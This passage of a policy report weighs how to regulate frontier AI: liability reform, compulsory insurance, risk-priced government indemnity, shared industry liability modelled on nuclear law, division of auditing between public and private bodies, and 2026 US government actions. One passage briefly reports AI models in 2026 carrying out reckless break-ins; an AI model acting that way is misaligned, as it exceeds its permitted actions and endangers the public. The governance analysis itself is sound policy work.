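Ramakrishnan has since moved further from Weil's position. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. By 2026, with dangerous capabilities emerging, Ramakrishnan considered regulation urgent, partly because fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

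Strict liability would not solve this problem, because evidence that a developer knew about a danger could still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could even encourage riskier releases. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its records may show that an attacker used the model, but if it publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. A jury applying negligence law could at least find that publishing the weights was careless. Because strict liability disregards carelessness when deciding whether the developer owes compensation, it gives the developer more reason to choose the release that is harder to trace.

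Weil argued in a July 2026 manuscript that negligence law cannot hold a developer liable for a failure that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find that releasing the model at all was negligent, as courts have done with drugs too dangerous for anyone to use.

Legislatures could make developers less reluctant to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against developers that fail to look for harm or to hire independent investigators, and personal liability for directors after a catastrophe. Directors could not pay for a catastrophe either, but they would risk losing their own money. Weil's insurance requirement might also help, since a developer that had avoided looking for dangers would have little evidence to show an insurer. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough without outside checks on developers' work.

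### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can increase the money available to victims and make a developer pay for part of a risk before anything goes wrong. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model.

Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the insurance requirement works only if courts would hold the developer liable. If the developer would owe nothing after an attack, its insurer would owe nothing either and could charge almost nothing for the risk.

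Weil told AXRP that the largest policies cover about $10 billion, which would compensate for about 700 deaths at the official US value of a life. If a developer had a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of damage and was certain to be held liable, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $100 million. That is only 1% of the expected harm, which would be $10 billion.

Insurers are also withdrawing cover for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 news report that US state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A law requiring developers to carry insurance might therefore also have to require insurers to offer it.

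Even if insurers sold enough cover, they might not make AI safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base their doubts on cyber insurance. Insurers had little data on attacks, relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry. Customers therefore saved little by improving their security. Insurers failed to predict a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many premiums afterwards. Some of the lawyers they supplied after an attack discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case victims used the findings in court.

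*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) is more hopeful about insurers. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and an AI insurer could test a model directly. Early nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from, but their estimate of one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor turned out to be roughly right. The latest government estimate at the time was one in 20,000 years.

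The nuclear record shows that insurers can price a rare danger well. It is weaker evidence that insurers make companies safer, because public inspectors also worked in the same plants. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that governments should require companies to disclose more about risks and incidents, which would help both insurers and regulators.

A rich developer could meet an insurance requirement through a *captive*, an insurer it owns, but this would add no independent check. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends banning captives for this purpose, limiting the requirement to catastrophes, and encouraging developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer they own together. Each member would have reason to object if another took reckless risks.

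Developers could also raise money from investors in advance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose the money if a defined catastrophe happened. The fund would exist even if the developer went bankrupt, though it would still have to be large enough to cover a meaningful share of the damage.

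### A government indemnity priced by risk

Trout proposes that the government promise to cover catastrophic losses and, in return, require developers to pay a fee for each training run above a set level of computing power. In the catastrophe example, a correctly priced fee would be $10 billion if the developer took no care and $500 million if it took ideal care. The developer would pay whether or not victims ever sued, and it could afford the fee even though it could not cover the losses from a catastrophe.

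This is a version of Pigou's corrective tax, and setting it requires an estimate of the risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. In theory, each does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. Developers would want to report low risks to reduce their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

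Experts may still be wrong even though the survey can reward them for honesty. Trout also recommends making the fee depend on computing power, so the fee would reward other precautions only if the survey covered them. Trout criticises a nuclear indemnity programme for a similar fault, because the government based fees on a plant's maximum power and operators paid no less for running it carefully.

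Trout would spend the fees on safety research, with more public money going to projects that several developers support. This favours research that helps the whole industry. The matching formula sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

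### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which officials might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The plan is modeled on the associations through which American insurers cover claims when one of them fails.

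Suppose that in the catastrophe example the other developers could pay $600 billion between them. The responsible developer still has only $100 billion to lose, so its own financial reason to take care does not change. But with a 50% chance of a successful suit, the other developers face an expected loss of $3 billion. If the responsible developer took ideal care, that loss would fall by $2.85 billion, almost twice the cost of the care, so the others would gain even if they paid for all of it. Coase's idea of bargaining could work here, because only a handful of AI companies would have to negotiate.

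Developers would need to see enough of one another's work to judge the risk, and they might use the same meetings to limit competition. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption for safety agreements, which would need careful limits. A reckless newcomer could also bankrupt several careful companies. Friedman would generally make the developer at fault exhaust its own money first, so that it could not take risks at its rivals' expense. The plan also does nothing unless a court first finds somebody liable.

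### The nuclear precedent

The United States has combined several of these ideas since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. A plant's owner must pay for public damage from an accident, and the owner loses most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Owners must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to a limit. This is close to Friedman's plan, except that owners owe the same amount for every reactor, however safely they run it.

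The Code of Federal Regulations for August 2026 sets each reactor's maximum contribution at $158,026,000 per accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that comes to about $15 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the site's own insurance and a possible 5% surcharge bring the total to $16.3 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay more.

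The scheme also requires reactor owners to show every year that they could pay their share, for example with a letter of credit or proof of sufficient cash. However, they have to pay at most about $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full contributions could take more than six years.

The American nuclear insurance system has worked well for small accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total cost of claims and litigation at about $71 million. Claims from an American accident have not yet exceeded a site's private insurance, so the second layer of coverage, which reactor operators fund jointly, remains untested.

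The liability limits look low compared with the damage from a major disaster. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in public damage, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limits a subsidy because the public bears any costs above them. Supporters reply that victims have a secure source of money and may receive it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

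Weil opposes copying the nuclear liability limits for AI, because developers would have no financial reason to prevent damage above them. A $16.3 billion fund would cover about 8% of the damage from a $200 billion grid attack. Congress could copy the shared fund and the yearly checks without limiting what the responsible developer owed. There are far fewer AI developers than reactors, so each developer would have to promise much more. Five developers would need to contribute more than $3 billion each to match the nuclear fund.

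### Which harms the reforms would reach

The table compares the reforms by their effect on what a developer pays.

| Reform | Chance of paying | Ability to pay | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Higher | Little change | Traceable accidents a developer can afford | Victims must still identify the model |
| Near-miss damages | Higher if small failures come first | Collects before the developer is ruined | Dangers with frequent warning signs | Some dangers give no warning |
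| Compulsory insurance | No change | Higher, up to the policy limit | Accidents of up to about $10 billion | Exclusions and low limits |
| Government indemnity | Certain, through the fee | The fee is much smaller than the damage | Large risks that experts can estimate | The fee may be badly wrong |
| Shared residual liability | No change for the responsible developer, higher for its rivals | Higher, up to the industry's assets | Disasters too large for one company | Courts must first find someone liable |

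All of these reforms work less well against deliberate attacks. Some courts may decide that an attacker's crime was unforeseeable, and others may protect AI developers from such claims on policy grounds, as some have protected gun makers. Near-miss damages also require an injured person to sue. If police arrested a group before it released a virus, there might be no such person, even though the plot had revealed a grave danger. Weil accepts that a developer may be unable to keep out a hostile state's hackers, however much it expects to pay in damages, and suggests regulation and direct government help with security.

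A legislature could still assign more of the cost of attacks to developers. Price-Anderson covers theft and sabotage as well as accidents, so victims of a covered attack on a reactor would not have to find a saboteur who could pay them. Similar coverage for AI would close part of the gap, but developers and insurers would bear a risk that changes as attackers learn.

After human extinction, nobody could sue, and no insurer or government could pay. Only a charge collected beforehand could affect the developer's choices. Suppose the government valued each of the world's 8 billion people at the US figure of $14.2 million. A training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would then carry a fee of about $114 billion, more than the developer in the catastrophe example owns. If the chance were one in a billion, the fee would be about $114 million. Experts have no data that could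 settle which probability is closer to the truth, so the fee could either stop development or barely affect it.

### A rule for deciding what remains

A regulator can decide whether to keep a harm on its list by estimating how much a programme would still save after the best feasible reforms had made developers more careful. If the saving exceeds the programme's cost across a reasonable range of estimates, the regulator should keep the harm on the list.

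The table applies this rule to three programmes from the earlier comparison. The effects of the reforms are invented, based on the assumption that liability works well against faulty hospital software, less well against attacks on a grid, and poorly against an engineered pandemic.

| Harm | Cost of the programme per year | Harm it avoids today | Reduction in incidents from reforms | Harm it avoids after reforms |
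|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hospital software | $5 million | $50 million | 90% | $5 million |
| Attack on a power grid | $400 million | $800 million | 50% | $400 million |
| Engineered pandemic | $100 million | $250 million | 10% | $225 million |

The hospital and grid programmes now only break even, while the pandemic programme still saves more than twice its cost. A regulator's strongest remaining cases are therefore pandemics, theft of model weights by hostile states, and loss of control that causes more damage than the industry could pay for. Very large attacks on infrastructure are probably also among them, because reforms are unlikely to make developers certain to be liable for an attacker's crime. Damage to public information is also still a case for regulation, since few victims could claim, but a regulator should act only where it has an affordable remedy. Courts and insurers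 are better placed to handle most unreliable products and other accidents that can be traced to a developer able to pay.

Tsalidis's bill is still a proposal, and a legislature might weaken it before passing it. Until a reform becomes law, the regulator should base its decision on the savings under current law, though it might avoid building a large permanent office for a harm that courts could soon handle.

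Several developments would justify moving more harms to the courts and insurers. A court might make a developer pay for an attack that a criminal carried out with its model. Insurers might offer $100 billion of cover that included hostile attacks, and charge careful developers much less than careless ones. Near misses might also be common. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 resemble the cases Weil has in mind, since the models acted recklessly and could have done far more damage than they did. If victims of such incidents won damages for the risk of that greater harm, and developers then fixed the underlying behaviour, the case for leaving loss of control partly to the courts would be stronger. The case for doing the same with pandemics would remain weak unless near misses were frequent there too.

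The regulator would have more to do if insurers kept excluding AI or judges ruled that attacks were unforeseeable, because the public might then still pay for accidents that a developer could easily afford.

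## Deciding which tasks need a public body

A regulator that decides to act on engineered pandemics does not have to do all the work itself. The work includes designing a test of whether a model could help make a virus, running the test, and judging the result. A government could assign each task to its own staff, auditors it appoints, auditors the developer chooses, or the developer.

The developer's staff know the model best, but a bad result would hurt their employer. Auditors chosen by the developer can recruit quickly, but may be lenient because they want to be hired again. Public employees can see classified intelligence and do not depend on the developer for work, but governments are slow to recruit specialists.

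### Three steps for dividing the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) derives a three-step method from the way other risky industries divide such tasks. The first step is to judge how critical a task is, based on four factors: the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verifying the company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor would see. The more critical the task, the more the auditor's independence matters compared with speed and cost.

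In the second step, a government considers efficiency by working out how many audits it will need, how rare the necessary skills are, and who already has the staff and access or could get them soonest. In the third step, it chooses the auditor that best fits the results of the first two steps. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, suits critical tasks, and private auditors suit routine, high-volume tasks.

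Stein and colleagues developed the method by comparing nine auditing regimes, eight American and one from the European Union. They used rough public indicators for each part of criticality. They estimated harm to outsiders from Britain's national risk register, and uncertainty from the length of the industry's technical standards and the share still being drafted. They judged the cost of verification by how intrusive the tests are, and sensitivity by the strictest secrecy rules that apply.

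The table lists the regimes from most to least public involvement. The last column averages the four ratings, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| Regime | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of verification | Sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | Medium | Medium | High | 2.5 |
| Aircraft safety | Medium | Medium | High | High | 2.5 |
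| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | 2.25 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 1.75 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Medium | Low | Low | High | 1.75 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | Low | Low | High | 2.0 |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | 1.75 |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | 1.5 |
| Ratings of financial securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | 1.5 |

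Public bodies do more where the work is more critical. The one exception is power grids, which rank fourth for criticality but sixth for public involvement, because the regulator helps write the standards and leaves most of the checking to others. We cannot tell from this comparison whether that is a sensible way to save resources or a mistake.

The nuclear case, for example, gets two high ratings because a reactor accident could be catastrophic for people nearby and details of a plant's defences would help an attacker. The other two ratings are medium because inspectors can verify a plant's claims with visits and simulations, and more than 2,000 pages of relevant standards already exist. The task is critical enough to need an independent auditor.

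At the second step, few companies run reactors, so public inspectors can handle the number of audits even if their agency grows slowly. Nuclear power scores 1,500 on the Herfindahl index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. Stein and colleagues treat 1,000 as high. Press attention also helps the agency win money for staff. A public body therefore suits the task, and this is roughly what happens in practice. Operators, private auditors and officials all help write the rules. Plant staff and public inspectors collect the evidence, and the inspectors judge it.

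Frontier AI looks similar in some respects. Stein and colleagues assume that two developers each have a quarter of the market and four others each have an eighth, which would give an index of 1,875. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for national security dangers, especially *white-box* tests, in which the tester can examine a model's internal workings. Private auditors could handle company procedures, most security checks and standard *black-box* tests, in which the tester only sends the model requests and reads its answers.

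Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States may need hundreds of public auditors for advanced AI. One of their methods takes the number of public staff per dollar of revenue in another industry and applies it to the $25 billion American generative AI industry of 2024. The nuclear ratio gives 1,250 to 2,000 people, and the medical device ratio gives 100 to 200. This method works poorly now that AI revenue is much higher. At Anthropic's present revenue of about $67 billion a year, the nuclear ratio would give more than 3,000 auditors for that company alone, although it has only a few frontier models to test.

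Their survey of 11 specialists is a better guide. It suggests that if the risks prove serious, 10 to 100 people might need a month to test one model for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology. If six developers each released four major models a year, this testing would occupy 20 to 200 full-time staff, not counting those needed to check security or company procedures.

The study's design is a larger weakness than its staffing estimates. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of criticality from the effects of history and politics, and Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any regime prevents harm. They assume that a regime works well when the auditor suits the industry. Aircraft safety ranks second for public involvement, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a company certify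 too much of its own work.

### Conflicts of interest and secret information

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, adapts the method to the narrower question of who should design the tests. An AI company benefits from tests that its model will pass, and an outside tester that depends on AI companies for income benefits from pleasing them. The paper proposes a larger role for publicly accountable bodies when neither the company nor the tester has a strong enough reason to prevent the harm.

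The gap between the total cost of a failure and the developer's share of it helps identify which tasks need a public body. A developer that would pay for most of a failure wants an honest test, because one that overstated safety would cost it money later. That incentive is much weaker if the developer would pay only eight cents of each dollar of harm.

A second reason to use a public body is that some tests require classified information, though fewer do than officials might suppose. Some private employees can get security clearances, but companies find it hard to do classified work on a large scale and can't get access to the most sensitive material. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that many tests of biological risk don't require classified information. For example, a tester can learn a lot by checking how well a model helps someone whose ordinary laboratory procedure has gone wrong.

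They work through three examples. A public body should itself test whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon, because the designers may need classified information and deep access to the model. For a trial of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological knowledge, the government could pay several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to design tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for black-box tests of hacking ability, since much of the expertise is outside government.

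A public body can also reduce a conflict of interest without running the test itself. It could negotiate with the developer on the outside tester's behalf, so that the tester depends less on the developer's goodwill. METR's reviews of Anthropic show why this might help, since Anthropic could have vetoed one and removed important evidence from another.

Brundage and colleagues would leave more of the work to private auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, that models change too quickly for most agencies, and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. The government would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. They propose four levels of audit, and their cost estimates are very uncertain.

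| Level | What the auditors do | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Spend months interviewing staff, reading internal records and repeating some of the company's tests | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud |
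| 3 | Monitor the whole company for several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Check continuously for deliberate cheating | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought the third would be very difficult and the fourth was not yet feasible. These limits are a problem for harms with a large cost gap, where a developer has the most to gain by hiding bad results. Until auditors can reliably detect deception, they will need some help from a public body with the power to demand records and punish false statements.

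Private auditors also need supervision. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop their frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. AI auditors would have the same problem, because there are only a few frontier developers. The proposed remedies include waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. From the third level up, someone other than the developer would have to pay.

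Robert Trager of Oxford University co-wrote all three works, and Thurnherr and colleagues built on Stein's framework, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, their reasoning suggests a way to divide the work of handling dangers that courts and insurers handle badly.

| Task | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test for detailed help with bioweapons | Public body | Testers may need classified information |
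| Run laboratory trials with novices | Outside researchers, with public money | The trials need rare skills but few secrets |
| Test hacking on simulated networks | Accredited private testers, with public spot checks | Others can repeat the test cheaply |
| Inspect protection against foreign spies | Public body | Inspectors need intelligence about the spies |
| Test for loss of control | Experts whom a public body appoints and pays | The risk is uncertain and few people have the skills |
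| Check routine records and procedures | Accredited private auditors | The work is standard and there is a lot of it |
| Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Public body | The public would bear most of the cost |

### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, whose argument about a $5 trillion cyberattack opened the case for public action, had earlier proposed a more private system. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) would have the government license private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm users caused with their models, but not from civil rights or consumer protection law.

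Ball expects a single central regulator to adapt too slowly, and also objects to one on political grounds. Several certifiers could try different standards and compete on cost and method, with safeguards to stop them from competing on leniency. They would certify whole companies rather than single models, because models change almost weekly and a company may use risky models internally that it never sells.

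The weakness is that the reward, protection from lawsuits, is worth only what a developer expects to lose in court. For harms with a large cost gap, that is far less than the damage. The developer in the earlier catastrophe example expected to lose $500 million in court, so it would refuse a certificate that required it to spend the ideal $1.5 billion on care.

The developer would accept a cheaper certificate. If it required $400 million of care, the chance of disaster would fall from 1% to about 0.45%, and society's total expected cost would fall from $10 billion to about $4.9 billion, a large gain from a voluntary scheme. But the scheme works best where liability law is already strong. If the chance of a successful suit were 2%, as in the low estimate for a grid attack, instead of 50%, the developer would pay no more than $20 million for protection, and society's cost would fall by less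 than 4%.

But protecting certified developers from lawsuits can do harm where liability works well. The developer facing a possible $1 billion accident already spent about $38 million on care because it feared lawsuits. If a certificate required only $20 million of care and removed that fear, the developer would save money by getting certified and cutting its care to the minimum. Society would be about $38 million worse off, and the victims would lose their right to compensation from the developer.

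A legislature could keep the private certifiers but require a certificate for the few dangers with the largest gaps, leaving liability in place for everything else. Developers would lose the choice Ball wants to give them, but certifiers could still compete. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes giving models to the government for national security tests before release, so even a mostly private system would need some public testers.

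### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

So far the developer in each example has known the true risk and ignored the part that others would bear. A developer might instead sincerely believe its product is safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that taxes on harm then stop working properly, even when the developer can pay them.

In an invented example based on their model, a new AI product is worth $100 to each of 100 million people, and the developer can charge that much. The product either does no harm to outsiders or does them $1,000 of harm per user. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 40%, so it expects $400 of harm per user and does not want a full release. The developer puts the chance at 5%.

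*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the tax argument most fully. If the government taxes harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay only $50 per user. It therefore expects a profit and releases the product to everyone at once. The regulator expects society to lose $30 billion before anyone withdraws the product.

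The government could instead charge the $400 of expected harm in advance. This stops the full release, but the developer may still want to try the product on some users, at a loss, to find out whether it is safe. The more users take part, the more likely they are to reveal the truth. In the model, the best number of test users is:

κ · (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

Here N is the population and κ is the number of test users that would be enough to reveal the risk for certain. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a smaller test reveals. When α is low, even small tests are informative. Λ is the expected later gain per person if the test gives a clear answer, divided by the expected loss from each test user.

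Suppose κ is 25 million, α is one half, and the test and the later release have equal weight. The regulator thinks the product is 60% likely to be safe, so the expected later gain is $60 per person. Each test user costs society an expected $300, which is $400 of harm minus $100 of benefit. Λ is then 0.2, and the best test has 4 million users. The developer also loses $300 on each test user after tax, but it thinks the product is 95% likely to be safe. It would therefore test on about 10 million people, which the regulator estimates would leave society about $400 million worse off than a test on 4 million.

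A higher tax on optimistic developers could correct this, but the government cannot see what a developer believes. If it asked, developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator either allows a full release or limits the product to a test of a set size, here 4 million users. In the second, it uses the test results to approve the product or have it withdrawn. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because any developer more optimistic than the regulator would want a test at least that large. The rule also works when the developer could not pay for all the harm.

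Taxes and damages work better when developers know much more than officials, both broadly agree about the risk, and courts can make companies pay. These conditions are more common for harms with a small cost gap, so the model supports using courts for those harms.

Applying the model to catastrophes takes more care, because it assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users and stops when the product is withdrawn. A virus made with an AI model's help would need only one malicious user among the 4 million, and nobody could recall it afterwards. Publishing an AI model's weights is also irreversible. For a release that cannot be undone, the model's rule is to allow it only when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

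For such dangers, the first stage should use vetted experts in a secure setting rather than a sample of the public. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of the limited release they describe. The organisations that took part were defenders, so their experience can show what the model can do but gives little evidence of what criminals would do with it.

### How a regulator can make matters worse

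The two-stage rule looks ideal partly because the model assumes the regulator's view of the risk is the right one for society. A well-meaning regulator that knows less than the developer can cause large losses. If the developer's 5% estimate in the example were correct, each additional user would bring society an expected gain of $50, so limiting the product to 4 million people and excluding the other 96 million would cost society $4.8 billion during the test alone.

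A poor record of prediction is a warning sign. Before each test, the regulator could write down how likely it thinks each harm is and what result would change its mind. If it gives ten products a 40% chance of causing harm and none does, it is probably too pessimistic. If half of those it called safe cause harm, it is too optimistic. Another warning sign is that its staff can't explain a result without the developer's help. Stein and colleagues found that agencies in aviation, nuclear power and several other industries learned through continued access to companies' information, which allowed them to write more standard rules and, over time, to hand some audits to private auditors.

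A regulator may also come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call *regulatory capture*. Guerreiro and colleagues name it as a significant risk but leave it out of their model. Capture can make rules too lax, or too burdensome for newcomers. A requirement that cost each developer $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. Ball warns that a fixed definition of a frontier model will eventually cover such firms, because frontier technology soon becomes ordinary.

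One sign of capture is that the largest developers support a costly rule and officials can't name an incident it would have prevented. Other signs are that inspectors often leave to work for the companies they inspected, and that an agency never refuses or delays a large developer's release, even when the agency's own tests find problems. These signs don't prove capture, since a large company can support a good rule and a careful company can pass every test, but they are reasons for a legislature or an independent auditor to examine the agency's decisions.

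A weak rule can do harm even if the regulator is honest and well informed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a business that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, and each can spend money on safety. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the business can make the finished product less safe.

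Suppose a developer brings a medical chatbot to a safety score of 60, and a supplier to hospitals raises it to 80. The government then forbids the supplier to sell anything that scores below 70. Before the rule, the developer could not count on the supplier to make up for poor work. Now the developer can stop at 40, because the supplier must raise the score to 70 before selling the chatbot, and the supplier stops there. The final score is 10 points lower than it was before the rule, although every product complies.

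Laufer and colleagues find that a stronger standard that applies to both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. In Tsoy's model of a similar market, however, a minimum standard never lowered investment in safety, so a regulator should check its own data for the backfiring effect. It should suspect the effect if a new minimum is below the level most products already reach, if scores then fall and cluster just above that minimum, or if developers cut their safety work after a rule takes effect for their customers. The remedy would be to raise the minimum and apply it to developers as well.

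## What governments have chosen, compared with the principle

The United States, the European Union, Britain and China all chose their AI priorities without calculating cost gaps. All but China have still singled out much the same few dangers for special attention. The table shows their positions in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Harms chosen | What triggers the rules | Who enforces them | Fit with the cost gap |
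|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Cyberattacks above all, with biological and chemical weapons in voluntary tests | A secret hacking benchmark, or a decision by officials | Commerce Department, through export controls | Right subject, erratic method |
| California (SB 53) | Catastrophes from weapons, crimes by AI or loss of control | 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties starting at $500 million in revenue | State attorney general | Close, but penalties are tiny |
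| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | The same as California | The same as California | A new state office and the attorney general | The same as California |
| European Union (AI Act) | Systemic risks from the largest models, and a long list of high-risk uses | 10²⁵ operations for models, purpose for uses | The European Commission's AI Office for models, national authorities for uses | Close for models, partial for uses |
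| United Kingdom | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and loss of control | None, because testing is voluntary | Nobody | Right subject, no power |
| China | Forbidden content, with some consumer harms | Offering the public a service that could sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Weak |

### The United States: tests, an order and an export ban

The federal government began by testing models without regulating them. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which would harm the public far more than developers. But developers submit their models voluntarily, so one that expects a bad result can decline the test, and CAISI cannot make developers fix the problems it finds.

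The administration went further because of Mythos. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The order directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

Section 3 covers new models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the framework. If it does, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Conner's 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

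A trigger based on a model's abilities targets harms that fall on the public better than one based on its developer's size, because those abilities largely determine how much harm the model could do to strangers. But this benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not set off the trigger. Starting with hacking is defensible because the public evidence is stronger there than in biology, but an engineered pandemic could do far more damage than a blackout caused by hacking.

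Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users and restored them on 1 July.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts these events and concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. Adam Conner wrote both that article and the one in Lawfare, so they count as one opinion. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics,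 reached the same conclusion in June.

A licensing system normally has a published standard, an official who applies it, and a penalty for going ahead without approval. The American system has the official and, judging by what happened to Anthropic, the penalty, but it has no published standard. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not release it, and according to Conner, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers.

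The invented figures used earlier for a model like Mythos give a rough idea of what such a withdrawal might achieve. Withdrawing the model for 19 days would save outsiders about $50 million in expected attacks but cost them about $31 million in missed repairs, a net gain of $19 million. Anthropic's sales averaged about $183 million a day in the following quarter. If the company and its customers lost benefits worth just 1% of 19 days' sales at that rate, they would lose about $35 million, more than outsiders gained. The result would be reversed for a much more dangerous model, so the case for the ban depends on evidence that officials have not made public.

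Export controls are also poorly suited to this purpose. They restrict access by nationality, although an American criminal could use the same model to shut down a power grid. The government can impose them quickly partly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as another example of government by broad executive discretion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the resulting system arbitrary and suggests that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon.

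The suspicion may be unfair, but secrecy makes it hard to dispel. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. That disclosure could usefully include the incident officials feared and who would have suffered from it, so that a judge could distinguish danger to the public from irritation with a supplier.

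The administration's next step, by contrast, was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

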